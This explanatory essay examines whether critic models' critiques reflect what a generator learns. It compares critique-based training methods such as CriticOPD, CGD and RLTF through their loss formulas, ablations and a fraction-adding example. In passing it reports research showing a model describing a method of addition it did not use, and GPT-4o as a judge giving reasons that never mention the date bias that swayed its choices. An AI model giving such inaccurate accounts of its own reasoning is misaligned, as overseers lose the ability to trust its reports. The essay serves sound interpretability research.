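# Do critic models' explanations reflect what a generator has learned?

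## What can a critic's explanation be faithful to?

Developers often use one large language model, a program that produces text, to help train another. The model being trained, called the generator (or the learner, student or actor in some research papers), answers a question. A second model, the critic, reads the answer and writes a critique, which says in ordinary language what is wrong with the answer and how to fix it. The training procedure then uses the critique to change the generator so that it answers later questions better.

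A critique can correctly describe a generator's mistake without describing what the generator learned in training. Suppose a critique identifies a mistake about fractions, and the generator stops making it after training. Sometimes the generator will have learned what the critique explained, but it can also have learned something else.

### From a comment to changed weights

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. When the model makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts these weights to improve its performance, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result of training is a set of adjusted weights without labels, and nobody can simply read them to find out what the model now does differently. An explanation in words has to come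 from another source, and the critique is one candidate.

Many critiques never change the generator's weights. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts the uses of verbal feedback by when it takes effect. A comment that step 3 went wrong, and that the model should divide by 2 there, can redirect a single answer without changing the model. If developers instead train the model on the feedback, its weights change, and so does every later answer. Only then is there a learned change to describe, meaning the difference that training makes to the generator's behaviour and internals.

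*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) presents a method of this kind, CriticOPD. In its main experiment, the generator is a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, and the critic is a larger model from the same family. The generator attempts a maths problem. If it fails, the critic receives the problem, the correct final answer and the failed solution in numbered paragraphs. It then lists the errors, giving the paragraph number, the wrong sentence and a short fix for each. With the critique in view, the generator rewrites its solution from the last listed error onwards. The critic model then computes the probability of each word in the rewrite, also with the critique in view. Training moves the generator's probabilities, computed without the critique, towards those of the critic model.

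Distillation trains one model to match another's outputs or probabilities. Here, the critique is what papers call privileged information, meaning text that is available during training but not when people use the generator.

The critic is usually the stronger model, but in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) a weaker model comments on a stronger model's answers. The teacher and student can also be the same model. Kara and Ersoy (2026) explain this setup in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*. The student receives only the question, the "self-teacher" also receives the feedback, and training brings the student's output probabilities into line with the self-teacher's. In all these methods, the generator learns to imitate how a model behaves when it has a critique to read. The weights therefore take in the critique's effect on that model rather than its text, and this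 effect may differ from anything the critic wrote.

### A scheme that asks for faithful critiques

*The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, proposes a general, conceptual scheme for training with critics. It addresses models that outperform human experts, for which human labels become too unreliable to train on. An attacker writes questions meant to make the learner (the generator) fail, and the learner answers them. The critic explains why each answer is good or bad, and the learner improves from the explanation, with human experts stepping in on a small proportion of cases. The process then repeats. Different versions of a single underlying model can fill all three roles. Huang and colleagues thought the scheme feasible in some areas, such as mathematics and code.

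Huang and colleagues want critiques that are "scalable, faithful, and learnable". A critique is scalable if the critic can supply it in bulk without a human expert behind each case, and learnable if it is easy to use for improving the learner. They do not define "faithful". They ask how faithfulness could be ensured and evaluated, but say only that the problem is close to self-evaluation (a model judging its own results), probability calibration (answers given with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time) and confidence estimation. All three assess whether a critic is right, or whether it can tell when it is likely to be right, but none compares the critique with anything in the learner.

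In the same paper, they described using critiques to improve a learner as under-explored. The 2026 methods above have done much to fill that gap. But they are evaluated by the generator's test scores, which a learnable critique can raise whether or not it is faithful to anything.

### Plausible, correct, faithful

The standard terms come from research on explaining models' decisions. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a component that learns from human-written justifications to justify a model's decisions. Its output will sound right but isn't guaranteed to match what the model did. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation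 may be the worst case of all when important decisions depend on it, as when a judge reads an explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

Discussing critics requires one more term, correctness. A correct critique is right about the task and about the error in the answer. Readers who know the subject will usually find a correct critique plausible. After checking that its arithmetic is sound, they also accept a claim about the generator that the arithmetic cannot support.

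An explanation's correctness can even be evidence against its faithfulness. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that picks B when the right answer is A. If the model's explanation argues for A, it will resemble a human explanation more closely and score better on measures of that resemblance, but it cannot be the reason the model picked B.

Human readers also cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by judging the quality of its text. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that readers who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. To show that usefulness is no better a test, they imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words a model relied on, but in fact highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users come to trust the sensible-looking highlights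 and do better at their task, although none of the highlights show what the model relied on.

The same caution applies to a critique that helps training. The Qwen3-1.7B generator averaged 54.65 on six maths benchmarks with CriticOPD, compared with 50.08 after ordinary distillation from the same teacher. The method works, but these scores don't show whether the generator learned what the critic wrote.

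Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than as yes or no. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always fail to match the model's behavior on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and task, and over which range of inputs.

### An invented example: one half plus one third

In an invented example, a generator is given the sum 1/2 + 1/3 and answers 2/5. The critic writes that you can't add fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms, and that halves and thirds first need a common denominator, here 6, which turns the sum into 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6. After the developers train the generator with this critique, it answers 5/6 without being shown a critique.

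It may have learned the general rule, which is to rewrite both fractions over a common denominator and then add the numerators. Or it may have learned a shortcut: put the sum of the denominators over their product. For 1/2 + 1/3 the shortcut gives (2 + 3)/(2 × 3) = 5/6. It is in fact right for every pair of unit fractions, the ones with 1 on top, because

1/a + 1/b = b/(ab) + a/(ab) = (a + b)/(ab).

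The shortcut fails with other numerators. For 2/3 + 1/4 it gives (3 + 4)/(3 × 4) = 7/12, but the right answer is 8/12 + 3/12 = 11/12. If the practice sums all use unit fractions, the generator gets full marks whether it has learned the shortcut or the correct method.

If the generator has learned the shortcut, the critique is correct about arithmetic but unfaithful to the learned change. The critic explained how to convert each fraction, numerator included, whereas the shortcut is common-denominator addition that treats both numerators as 1. A reader who relied on the critique would expect 11/12, but the generator would answer 7/12. A graded notion of faithfulness can still count the critique as partly faithful, because over unit fractions it leads a reader to expect exactly the answers that the generator gives.

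Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how several language models do basic arithmetic and found that they relied on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust general algorithm or memorised answers. The heuristics are neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number falling within a certain range, and together they produce the right result. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) later presented evidence of a more orderly mechanism, in which separate groups of neurons compute the result for each digit position independently. Right answers therefore do not show that a model uses the textbook method, though neither finding makes the fraction shortcut likely in any particular model.

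A documented case closely resembles the invented one. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes how the company's model Claude added 36 and 59. One path of computation approximated the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1. That method is correct, but the explanation was unfaithful because Claude had not added the numbers that way.

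Anthropic suggests this may happen because the model learns to explain maths by simulating explanations that people have written, but has to develop its own methods for doing the sums. Claude was explaining itself rather than another model, but if the suggestion is right, it applies at least as strongly to critics. A critic trained on thousands of textbook pages about common denominators will give the textbook explanation of 2/5 regardless of what happened inside the generator.

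### The error, the critic's reasons, the cause and the change

In the fraction example, a critique could be faithful to four things: the error in the answer, the critic's own reasons, the cause of the error in the generator, and the change the generator learned.

Anyone can check that 2/5 is wrong and that the critic has identified the faulty step, so matching the error is part of being correct. Critics do not always find the error. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) gave critics a reference solution and asked them to list the errors in wrong solutions, quoting each one verbatim and giving a reason. The strongest critic, GPT-5.2, quoted something within five sentences of a confirmed error in 57 to 67% of the wrong solutions, depending on the task. A small model that criticised its own work did so in 18 to 21%.

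The critic's own reasons are whatever led it to object. It may have worked through the sum, or it may have noticed that 2/5 differs from the reference answer of 5/6 in its instructions and added the explanation about denominators afterwards. The critique would read the same either way. CriticOPD gives its critic the reference answer so that it can criticise solutions to problems it cannot solve, which means the critic could object only because the answers differ.

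*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that a model's stated reasons can omit what influenced its verdict. The study attached made-up dates to two answers, 1950 to one and 2025 to the other, then had models choose the better answer and give a reason. On one set of factual questions, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points toward the answer with the recent date, but its written reasons never mentioned the dates.

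The cause of the error is whatever made the generator write 2/5. In the example, the critic's explanation is that the generator added the numerators and added the denominators. But the answer the critic is given also fits other causes. The generator could instead have put the number of fractions over the sum of the denominators, or it could have memorised a wrong sum.

The cause need not be ignorance of the rule, either. In an experiment in *Recovering Reliable Supervision*, a teacher model had to continue a student's wrong solutions to problems that the teacher could usually solve alone. Its accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.29 as it took over later in the solution, and at the latest point half of its failed continuations reached the student's wrong answer. Yet when the researchers asked the same teacher to point out errors in those solutions, between 73 and 81% of the errors it flagged were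 real, and this share held steady where its continuations mostly failed. A model can evidently recognise a mistake and still follow it. A critique that explains the rule to such a model would be correct about the error but wrong about its cause.

The learned change comes after the error, its cause and the critic's reasons, which are all in place when the critic finishes writing. It is the difference between the generator before and after an update that has not yet happened when the critic writes, so a critique can at best be a forecast of it. An update also usually draws on a batch of many answers, so the change may not be attributable to any single critique. The forecast can be wrong even if the generator really did add tops and bottoms and the critic really did object for that reason, because training may still have installed the shortcut.

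### Why critiques look like a record of learning

People have practical reasons to use critiques as a record anyway. A model writes them, so nobody has to pay a human expert for each one, and in the experiments of Maniparambil and colleagues the student could even act as its own critic. Looking inside the generator takes far more work. Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits its method reveals takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, and the method captured a fraction of the model's computation. Critiques are also readable, unlike weights. A training run that uses critiques produces them as text, so a developer who keeps the logs already has a file of comments on each answer. Someone who wants to know what changed between two versions of a model could search that file for "denominator" in a few seconds.

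The wording of the research invites the same reading. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* describes a strong model that can "internalize the benefit of weak critiques". The benefit is better answers, but readers could easily take this to mean that the model has internalised the critiques themselves. Kara and Ersoy say, more carefully, that training makes the model retain the improvement that the extra context brought. A generator with the fraction shortcut has retained that improvement on every sum of two unit fractions.

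A critique is still some evidence about training, because it helped shape the update. Kara and Ersoy found that feedback aligned with the steps of a solution concentrates the training signal where the reasoning fails and leaves correct behaviour intact. Maniparambil and colleagues found that when the teacher is given a strong critic's critique, its probabilities shift at the faulty sentences, away from what the student wrote there. So one can infer from a good critique roughly where in the answer the training pushed. In the fraction example, it pushed against 2/5, and learning either the general rule or the shortcut would move the model away from that answer.

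## How does a critic's explanation change a generator's weights?

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, called its context. To train the model, developers choose a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly, and an algorithm shifts the model's weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The most common loss for a single token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token the developers wanted and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1.

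What the generator has to learn from a critique depends on how the critique enters this process. It can be part of the generator's context, where it affects the probabilities of later tokens but adds no loss of its own. It can be the target, the text whose tokens the generator has to predict. Or developers can leave it out when they compute the generator's loss, and use it only to produce better answers or scores for the generator to learn from.

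### Two early designs

*REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023) puts the feedback in the generator's context. On arithmetic word problems, the generator wrote an equation and received template-based feedback on errors such as a wrong operator. It then learned to write the right equation z from the problem x, a wrong equation z′ and the feedback f, with the loss −log p(z | x, z′, f). Only the tokens of the corrected equation carry loss. An oracle supplied the feedback during training, and a trained critic replaced it afterwards. With the critic's feedback, the smaller of two generators got 47.2% of equations right on a test set, against 34.1% for a fine-tuned model of the same size. That score measures the generator and the critic together, so it doesn't show how much of the feedback the generator's weights had absorbed.

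Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, removed the feedback before fine-tuning. People, rather than a model, wrote comments on summaries of Reddit posts, each naming the summary's most important shortcoming. A language model wrote five refined summaries given the comment, and the same model judged which one best incorporated it. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 to maximise log p(refinement | post), which doesn't include the comment, so the comment could affect the weights only through the wording of the refinement. If the refinement ignored the comment, the comment had no effect on the weights. The selection step guards against this only weakly, since human evaluators preferred the selected refinement to a randomly chosen one 56% of the time, with a margin of 3 points.

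Some later methods keep the critique in the training context, and others leave it out. Tayal and colleagues warn that keeping it may teach a model to follow all critiques, even wrong ones.

### Learning to write the critique

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained a generator to write critiques. It is given a question x and an answer y that may be wrong, and learns to produce the critique c by maximising log P(c | x, y). GPT-4o wrote the critiques for 50,000 questions from the web, and judged about 56% of the answers correct. The loss is computed only on the critique's tokens, so the weights have to store what is needed to judge an answer and to phrase the judgement as GPT-4o would.

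After training, however, the model is asked only to answer questions, not to write critiques. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.8 on six maths benchmarks before critique training and 57.1 after it, while the best model trained to imitate answers reached 50.4. Learning to critique solutions also made the model better at solving problems, which is possible because it uses the same weights for both. This does not show that the model now solves problems the way its critiques recommend. A generator could learn to write that fractions need a common denominator and still add them by some other method, much as Claude described carrying the 1 when it had not added that way.

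Training on critiques can also change behaviour that the critiques don't address. Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on the GPT-4o critiques, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, dropped from 76.9 to 55.6. They attribute the drop to the training objective, because training a model to write critiques makes it drift towards that format. Wang and colleagues had measured a modest improvement on the same test, but they started from a base model that was poor at following instructions.

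Reinforcement learning offers another way to use the critique as a target. In reinforcement learning the model attempts a task, receives a reward, and training makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, call their setting RLTF, and one of their two methods is feedback modelling. It adds a second loss to the reinforcement learning objective,

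−log p(critique | question, answer),

multiplied by a constant that sets how much it counts. The answer is held fixed in this second loss, so it trains only the prediction of the critique. On Knights and Knaves, a family of logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, a Llama model trained on rewards alone solved 37.3% at the first attempt. With feedback modelling it solved 88.0%.

Song and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation, for an idealised model trained on a fixed set of attempts, of why predicting criticism should make a model better at puzzles. When success is rare, rewards carry little information and move the model's internal representations along only a few directions. Predicting a critique gives a signal at every token and moves the representations along other directions too. On this account, the critique helps because it is a rich text to predict. The generator may then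 use the improved representations to solve puzzles in ways that don't appear in the critiques.

### Learning to use the critique

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues themselves prefer a method that they call Critique-Guided Distillation, or CGD. The generator first answers a prompt. A teacher model critiques that answer and then writes a refined one. The generator learns to produce the teacher's refined answer with the loss

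−log S(refined answer | prompt, first answer, critique),

where S is the probability that the generator (the student) assigns. As in REFINER, the critique is in the context and the loss falls on the corrected text. But in CGD the critique disappears once training is over. In use, the generator gets the prompt alone and answers in a single pass.

No term in this loss involves the probability of the refined answer given the prompt alone, which is all that users will give the model. Strictly, the weights only have to store how to turn a flawed answer plus a critique into a good answer, so any improvement without the critique has to come from generalisation. The Llama model did improve without it. Its average on five maths benchmarks rose from 41.3 to 46.9, while critique fine-tuning with the same teacher raised it only to 41.5.

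Kapusuzoglu and colleagues explain the gain by saying that the model internalises the process of correcting itself. To show that it learned concepts rather than memorising phrases, they compared critiques with refined answers in 50,000 training examples and found that only 5.7% of two-word sequences overlapped. But the teacher wrote both the critiques and the answers, so this figure describes the training data. It shows that the generator had little critique wording to copy from its targets, but not what it learned instead.

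### Learning from answers written with the critique's help

The second RLTF method, self-distillation, closes the gap between training and use. The generator answers a question, reads a critique of its answer and tries again. The training procedure then takes the second answer and treats it as a response to the original question, with the first answer and the critique removed. The update follows

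A × (gradient of log p(second answer | question)),

which is the direction that makes the second answer more probable as a first answer, scaled by a number A. If A is negative, the update makes the answer less probable.

A is the reward of the second answer minus the average reward of the first attempts. If two of the generator's eight first attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a correct second answer gets A = 0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. Song and colleagues chose this baseline because the usual one, the average reward of the second answers, can remove the training signal. If the critiques lead to eight correct second answers, each reward equals that average, so A is 0 and the generator learns nothing, although it still fails three times out of four without a critique.

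The generator wrote the second answer after seeing the critique, but the update treats it as an answer to the question alone. An exact correction would multiply each update by the answer's probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. This ratio can be tiny for a long answer. If 200 tokens are each only 10% less probable without the critique, it is 0.9 to the power of 200, or less than one in a billion. Song and colleagues found that dropping the correction and accepting some bias made training more stable and improved the final results. Self-distillation reached 80.2% on Knights and Knaves at the first attempt.

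*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Critique-GRPO, which works on a similar principle. It extends GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method in which the generator answers a question several times and each answer gets credit according to how its reward compares with the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, their rewards all equal the average, so the generator learns nothing from them. In that case, Critique-GRPO has the generator rewrite its answers using critiques and adds some of the rewrites to the group, giving priority to correct ones. One correct rewrite among seven failed answers raises the average reward to 0.125, so the rewrite gets a credit of 0.875 and each failed answer gets −0.125.

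The loss covers the tokens of the original answers and the rewrites, using the probabilities the generator assigns them given only the question. It gives extra weight to rewrite tokens to which the generator currently assigns low probability.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a closely related method, GOLF. For each token of a rewrite, GOLF computes a ratio u by dividing the token's probability given the question alone by its probability when the generator wrote it with the critiques in view. Suppose the critiques raised one token's probability from 0.008 to 0.8, so that u is 0.01, and another's from 0.72 to 0.8, so that u is 0.9. If the objective used u itself, the push on each token's log-probability would be proportional to u, and the first token would get a push 90 times weaker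 than the second. GOLF replaces u with u/(u + 0.1), which makes the push proportional to 0.1u/(u + 0.1)². The two pushes are then almost equal, at 0.083 and 0.090. The change keeps the push from becoming so weak on tokens that the generator would hardly have written without the critiques.

Results for this family of methods vary. Zhang and colleagues report average gains of about 15 to 22% from Critique-GRPO on several Qwen models. CriticOPD reports that the average score of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B fell from 34.07 to 31.85 with Critique-GRPO.

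### CriticOPD and the credit for each token

Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward gives every token of an answer the same credit, while CriticOPD assigns credit to each token separately. CriticOPD's generator rewrites a failed solution using the critique, then learns from the rewrite without seeing the critique. The critic model is the teacher and scores the rewrite.

Only the rewritten part carries loss. At each of its tokens, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the generator's, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are that equals zero when they match. In practice the method estimates this from the token that is actually in the rewrite. Write G(token) for the generator's probability, T(token) for the teacher's probability without the critique and T(token | critique) for the teacher's probability with it. The credit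 for the token is

log T(token | critique) − log G(token).

Positive credit makes the token more probable in the generator, and negative credit makes it less so. Adding and subtracting log T(token) changes nothing, but splits the credit into two parts:

log [T(token) / G(token)] + log [T(token | critique) / T(token)].

The left-hand part is what ordinary distillation from this teacher would give. The right-hand part is what the critique adds. It is positive if the critique raises the teacher's probability for the token and negative if the critique lowers it.

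Suppose the generator gives a token a probability of 0.1, and the teacher gives it 0.2 without the critique and 0.8 with it. Ordinary distillation contributes log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 and the critique contributes log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, for a total of 2.08. Suppose another token continues the error, and the generator gives it 0.6, while the teacher gives it 0.5 without the critique and 0.05 with it. Ordinary distillation contributes only −0.18, because the teacher without the critique gives the token almost the same probability as the generator does. The critique contributes −2.30, for a total of −2.48.

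*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* reports the same pattern. At 132 points where CriticOPD had cut a solution, the researchers compared two 64-token continuations, one that carried on with the error and one that corrected it. Under ordinary scoring, the correction received only 0.24 more credit per token than the error. With the critique in the teacher's context, the difference rose to 1.47. The first 32 tokens, close to where the two continuations diverge, accounted for 87% of the increase.

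So the critique accounts for most of the signal that favours the correction, but not necessarily because of the explanation it contains. CriticOPD attaches the reference answer to the list of errors and gives the teacher both. A token can get credit because the diagnosis made it more probable or because the reference answer did, and the formula can't distinguish between the two.

Maniparambil and colleagues measured the same log-ratio, with and without extra text in the teacher's context, on the student's original wrong answers. They subtracted the effect of an irrelevant text of the same kind, such as a critique of another problem's answer, and compared the first error with correct passages in the same answer. For Qwen3-1.7B, a reference solution shifted the log-ratio at errors by between −0.14 and +0.17 standard deviations on three sets of problems, so it barely penalized the errors. Critiques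 from a strong critic that had read the same reference solution shifted it by −0.54 to −0.90. The critic had already found the error, so the scoring could use that information.

The teacher shifted some probability from the erroneous tokens to very general ones. On the logic puzzles, with a critique in context, the teacher's most likely next token was an expression of doubt such as "Wait" or "But" at 23.9% of positions after an error, compared with 7.7% at control positions. With the reference solution in context instead, the share was 4.9% at both kinds of position. A generator that learns from these scores could develop a habit of interrupting its reasoning with expressions of doubt, regardless of what the critique said about the particular mistake.

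CriticOPD's own results also suggest that the student learned a rather general skill, mainly some ability to recover after going wrong. Students trained with and without CriticOPD continued partial solutions to problems outside the training data. When the partial solution was heading towards a right answer, the two students did equally well on average. When it was heading towards a wrong one, the CriticOPD student's success rate was 2.3 percentage points higher on average, and about 4 points higher late in the solution.

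### What the generator can lean on and what it must store

| Method | Is the critique in the generator's context during the update? | Tokens that carry the loss | What the weights must store |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFINER, CGD | Yes | The corrected equation or answer | How to use a critique to mend a flawed answer |
| Critique fine-tuning, RLTF feedback modelling | As the target | The critique (in RLTF, the answers also earn rewards) | How to judge an answer in the critic's words |
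| Fine-tuning on refinements, RLTF self-distillation | No | The refined or second answer | Whatever makes that answer probable from the question alone |
| Critique-GRPO | No | First answers and rewrites | Whatever makes the rewarded answers probable from the question alone |
| CriticOPD | No | The rewrite after the last error | Whatever makes the correction probable after the generator's own mistake |

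Training can push less on the generator's weights when the generator sees the critique. Take the sum 1/2 + 1/3 again, with a critique that works it through to 5/6. With the critique in its context, the generator could copy the result, and might give the right token a probability of 0.9. Without the critique, it might give 0.1. For the loss −log p, the push on the score that the model converts into this probability is 1 − p, so it is 0.1 with the critique and 0.9 without it, a ninefold difference. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that having the critique in context reduced the size of CGD's gradients by 27%. They take this as a sign that critiques offer a more direct path to the solution. The smaller gradients are equally consistent with the generator having less to store because it can read the critique.

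Song and colleagues tested the contrast more directly. In plain multi-turn reinforcement learning, the generator answers, reads the critique, answers again and earns rewards for both attempts. On Knights and Knaves, this method scored 35.2% on first attempts, compared with 37.3% for training without critiques and 80.2% for self-distillation. The generator had learned to use critiques but was little better at answering without them. On a puzzle called Binary Matrix, however, the plain method reached 95.0% on first attempts, compared with 12.5% for training without critiques. A generator that can rely on a critique may still store something useful, since both attempts draw on the same weights, but its loss can also fall without it doing so.

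Leaving the critique out forces the generator to store something, but what it can store is limited. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that if a teacher has private context, and the same visible text can go with different private contexts, the student can do no better than match the teacher's average over them. Suppose that after some line of working, half of the critiques lead the teacher to put 0.9 on one token and 0.1 on another, and the other half lead to the reverse. The student's best response is 0.5 for each. A loss of about 0.37 remains however long training goes on. This equals the mutual information between the private context and the teacher's next token, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The proof covers one direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. CriticOPD uses the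 opposite direction, which leads to a different kind of average but the same 0.5 in this example.

*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme case. A student writes a string of random bits and succeeds only if they are all the same. For ten bits, its chance is 1 in 512. A teacher sees the last bit of the student's finished string and recommends that bit at every position, so the teacher always succeeds when it writes a string itself. But the student cannot know the last bit in advance, so at each position it sees the teacher recommend 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The student already writes 0 and 1 equally often, so distillation from this perfect teacher changes nothing.

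A generator can usually learn more from critiques than that, because much of a critique can be worked out from the question and the flawed steps. The generator in CriticOPD can still see its own mistake, so in principle it can learn to notice it unaided, whereas it can't learn to read a reference answer it won't have. Hossain and colleagues let a small Qwen model continue its own failed solutions, and it reached the right answer 77% of the time with the reference solution in context and 37% without. When its original solution had been right, the figures were 99% and 95%. The teacher's advantage is thus greatest where it depends most on text the student won't have. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites work that attributes failures of self-distillation in mathematics to the averaging of teachers. A student may also learn to act as if the private text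 were present. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, calls this leakage and describes it as learning shortcuts that are missing at test time.

An improvement also doesn't prove that the private text caused it. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with a teacher that reasoned at length while the student answered directly. The student gained 3.1 points on held-out problems when the teacher's context included a polished solution, 1.8 when it included no solution, and 1.7 when it included the answer to a different problem. They used reference solutions, not critiques, but the same doubt applies to any method in which the teacher differs from the generator in more than having the critique. In CriticOPD the teacher is a larger model, so the left-hand part of the credit would be there without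 any critic.

### Why the critic's reason can drop out

A critique that misdiagnoses an error but recommends the right fix can train the generator just as well as one that diagnoses it correctly. Suppose one critic says that the generator added the tops and added the bottoms, and another says that it put the number of fractions over the sum of the denominators. Both then recommend converting to sixths. At most one of them is right about the cause of the error. If both critiques lead to the same second answer, RLTF self-distillation makes the same update for either, because its formula contains only the question, the second answer and the rewards. Critique-GRPO also makes the same update for either. In CriticOPD, the critique also affects the teacher's probabilities, so the updates are identical if both critiques shift those probabilities equally.

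In REFINER and CGD, the critique is in the generator's context, so its wording affects the weight update. But the loss scores only the corrected text, so a generator that ignores the diagnosis and copies the fix can score as well as one that follows the argument. Critique fine-tuning and feedback modelling do train the generator to reproduce the critic's reasons when it comments on an answer, but it may not use those reasons to find its own answers.

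A target that shows all its working does not rule out the fraction shortcut, even though the generator then has to produce 3/6 + 2/6 on the way to 5/6. In 1/2 + 1/3, the new numerator of each fraction is the other fraction's denominator. A generator that learns to copy the other denominator into the numerator will match every token of the correct working for unit fractions whose denominators share no factor, so its loss on them can be as low as that of a generator that learned the general rule. Given 2/3 + 1/4, it uses a common denominator, as the critic advised, but writes 4/12 + 3/12 = 7/12 instead of 8/12 + 3/12 = 11/12.

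## Does the content of the explanation affect what the generator learns?

The formulas show that a critic's reasons can drop out of an update, but not how often this happens. Researchers can find out by training copies of one generator with different critiques and keeping everything else the same. If a detailed diagnosis produces a better generator than a bare "this is wrong", something in the diagnosis affected the weights. Few experiments are this controlled. Some don't update the weights at all and vary only the text in the model's context, which shows how well a model can use a critique but not what it would learn from training.

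### Three critiques for the same corrected answers

CGD, which trains a generator to produce a teacher's refined answer with a critique in view, has had the cleanest test. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues took about 10,000 problems and made three training sets with the same first answers and the same refined answers. One set contained the original critiques, which identified the error in each answer. Another contained real critiques of answers to unrelated problems. The last repeated one generic sentence, which said that the answer was incorrect and asked for a corrected solution. The researchers trained with three random seeds per set and tested the models without critiques. The scores are percentages of problems solved:

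| Test | Relevant critiques | Unrelated critiques | Generic sentence | Before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 55.5 | 53.3 | 54.0 | 50.6 |
| AMC23 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 26.7 | 22.5 |
| AIME24 | 12.2 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| GSM8K | 85.5 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 85.3 |

Some of these gaps amount to very few problems. AIME24 has 30 problems, so relevant critiques led to 3.7 correct answers on average, the generic sentence to 2.3 and unrelated critiques to 2. AMC23 scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems, and the averages were 12.7, 10.7 and 7.3 in the same order. MATH-500 has 500 problems, and relevant critiques led to 7.5 more correct answers than the generic sentence and 11 more than unrelated critiques.

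The score gaps between relevant critiques and the generic sentence are larger than the typical variation between seeds, so they are probably not due to chance in training. But every seed was tested on the same problems, so that variation doesn't show how much the scores depend on which problems were chosen. A model with a 30% chance of solving each of 40 problems would typically score about three problems higher or lower on another such test, and the gap on AMC23 is two problems. The best evidence that relevant critiques help more is that they led to the highest scores on all three harder tests.

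On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, the critiques made no difference. A simple explanation is that none of the three training sets taught the model much about GSM8K problems, so the critiques had little learning to affect. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues say instead that the model was already near its ceiling. That is doubtful, because the same model reached 87.3 with CGD and 88.6 with critique fine-tuning when they trained it on problems derived partly from GSM8K.

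The generic sentence also did surprisingly well. On MATH-500, it produced 3.4 of the 4.9 points that the model gained with relevant critiques, or 69%. The share was 46% on AMC23 and 51% on AIME24. The refined answers explain much of this, since all three sets contained them. The teacher wrote those answers after reading the relevant critiques, so even the models trained with the generic sentence learned from the critiques indirectly. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of having a critique in the generator's context, but does not measure how much critiques help by improving the target answers.

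Unrelated critiques did worse than the generic sentence on all three harder tests, and on AMC23 they left the model below its starting point. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues take this to show that the model "reads and internalizes critique content during training". The result is better evidence that the model reads the critiques than that it internalizes them. A model that ignored the critiques would have done equally well with all three sets, so it must have processed them. But a long, irrelevant text could also disrupt training by distracting the model, without the model storing any of its content.

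Two further comparisons change more than the wording. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues removed the critiques and report a relative drop of up to 114% on AMC23. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100%, so they presumably divided by the lower score. A fall from 37.5 (CGD's score in the main experiment) to 17.5, or from 15 problems to 7, would match that figure. They also varied the share of wrong first answers in a set of 25,000 examples. Training only on wrong answers, with critiques that corrected them, gave the lowest average, 36.8. Training only on right answers gave 38.6, and an even mixture gave 39.9. Yet a judge model rated the critiques of wrong answers as more informative than those of right answers, at 4.36 out of 5 against 3.71. More informative critiques therefore do not guarantee a better generator, although the critiques may not have caused the lower average, because the first answers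 and targets changed too.

### A generic message that keeps the critic's cut

In CriticOPD, the critic's list of errors affects three things: where the generator resumes its failed solution, what the generator reads while rewriting it, and what the teacher reads while scoring the rewrite. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* includes versions that change only the text that both models read. Training changed the weights in every version. With one seed, Qwen3-1.7B averaged as follows on six maths tests:

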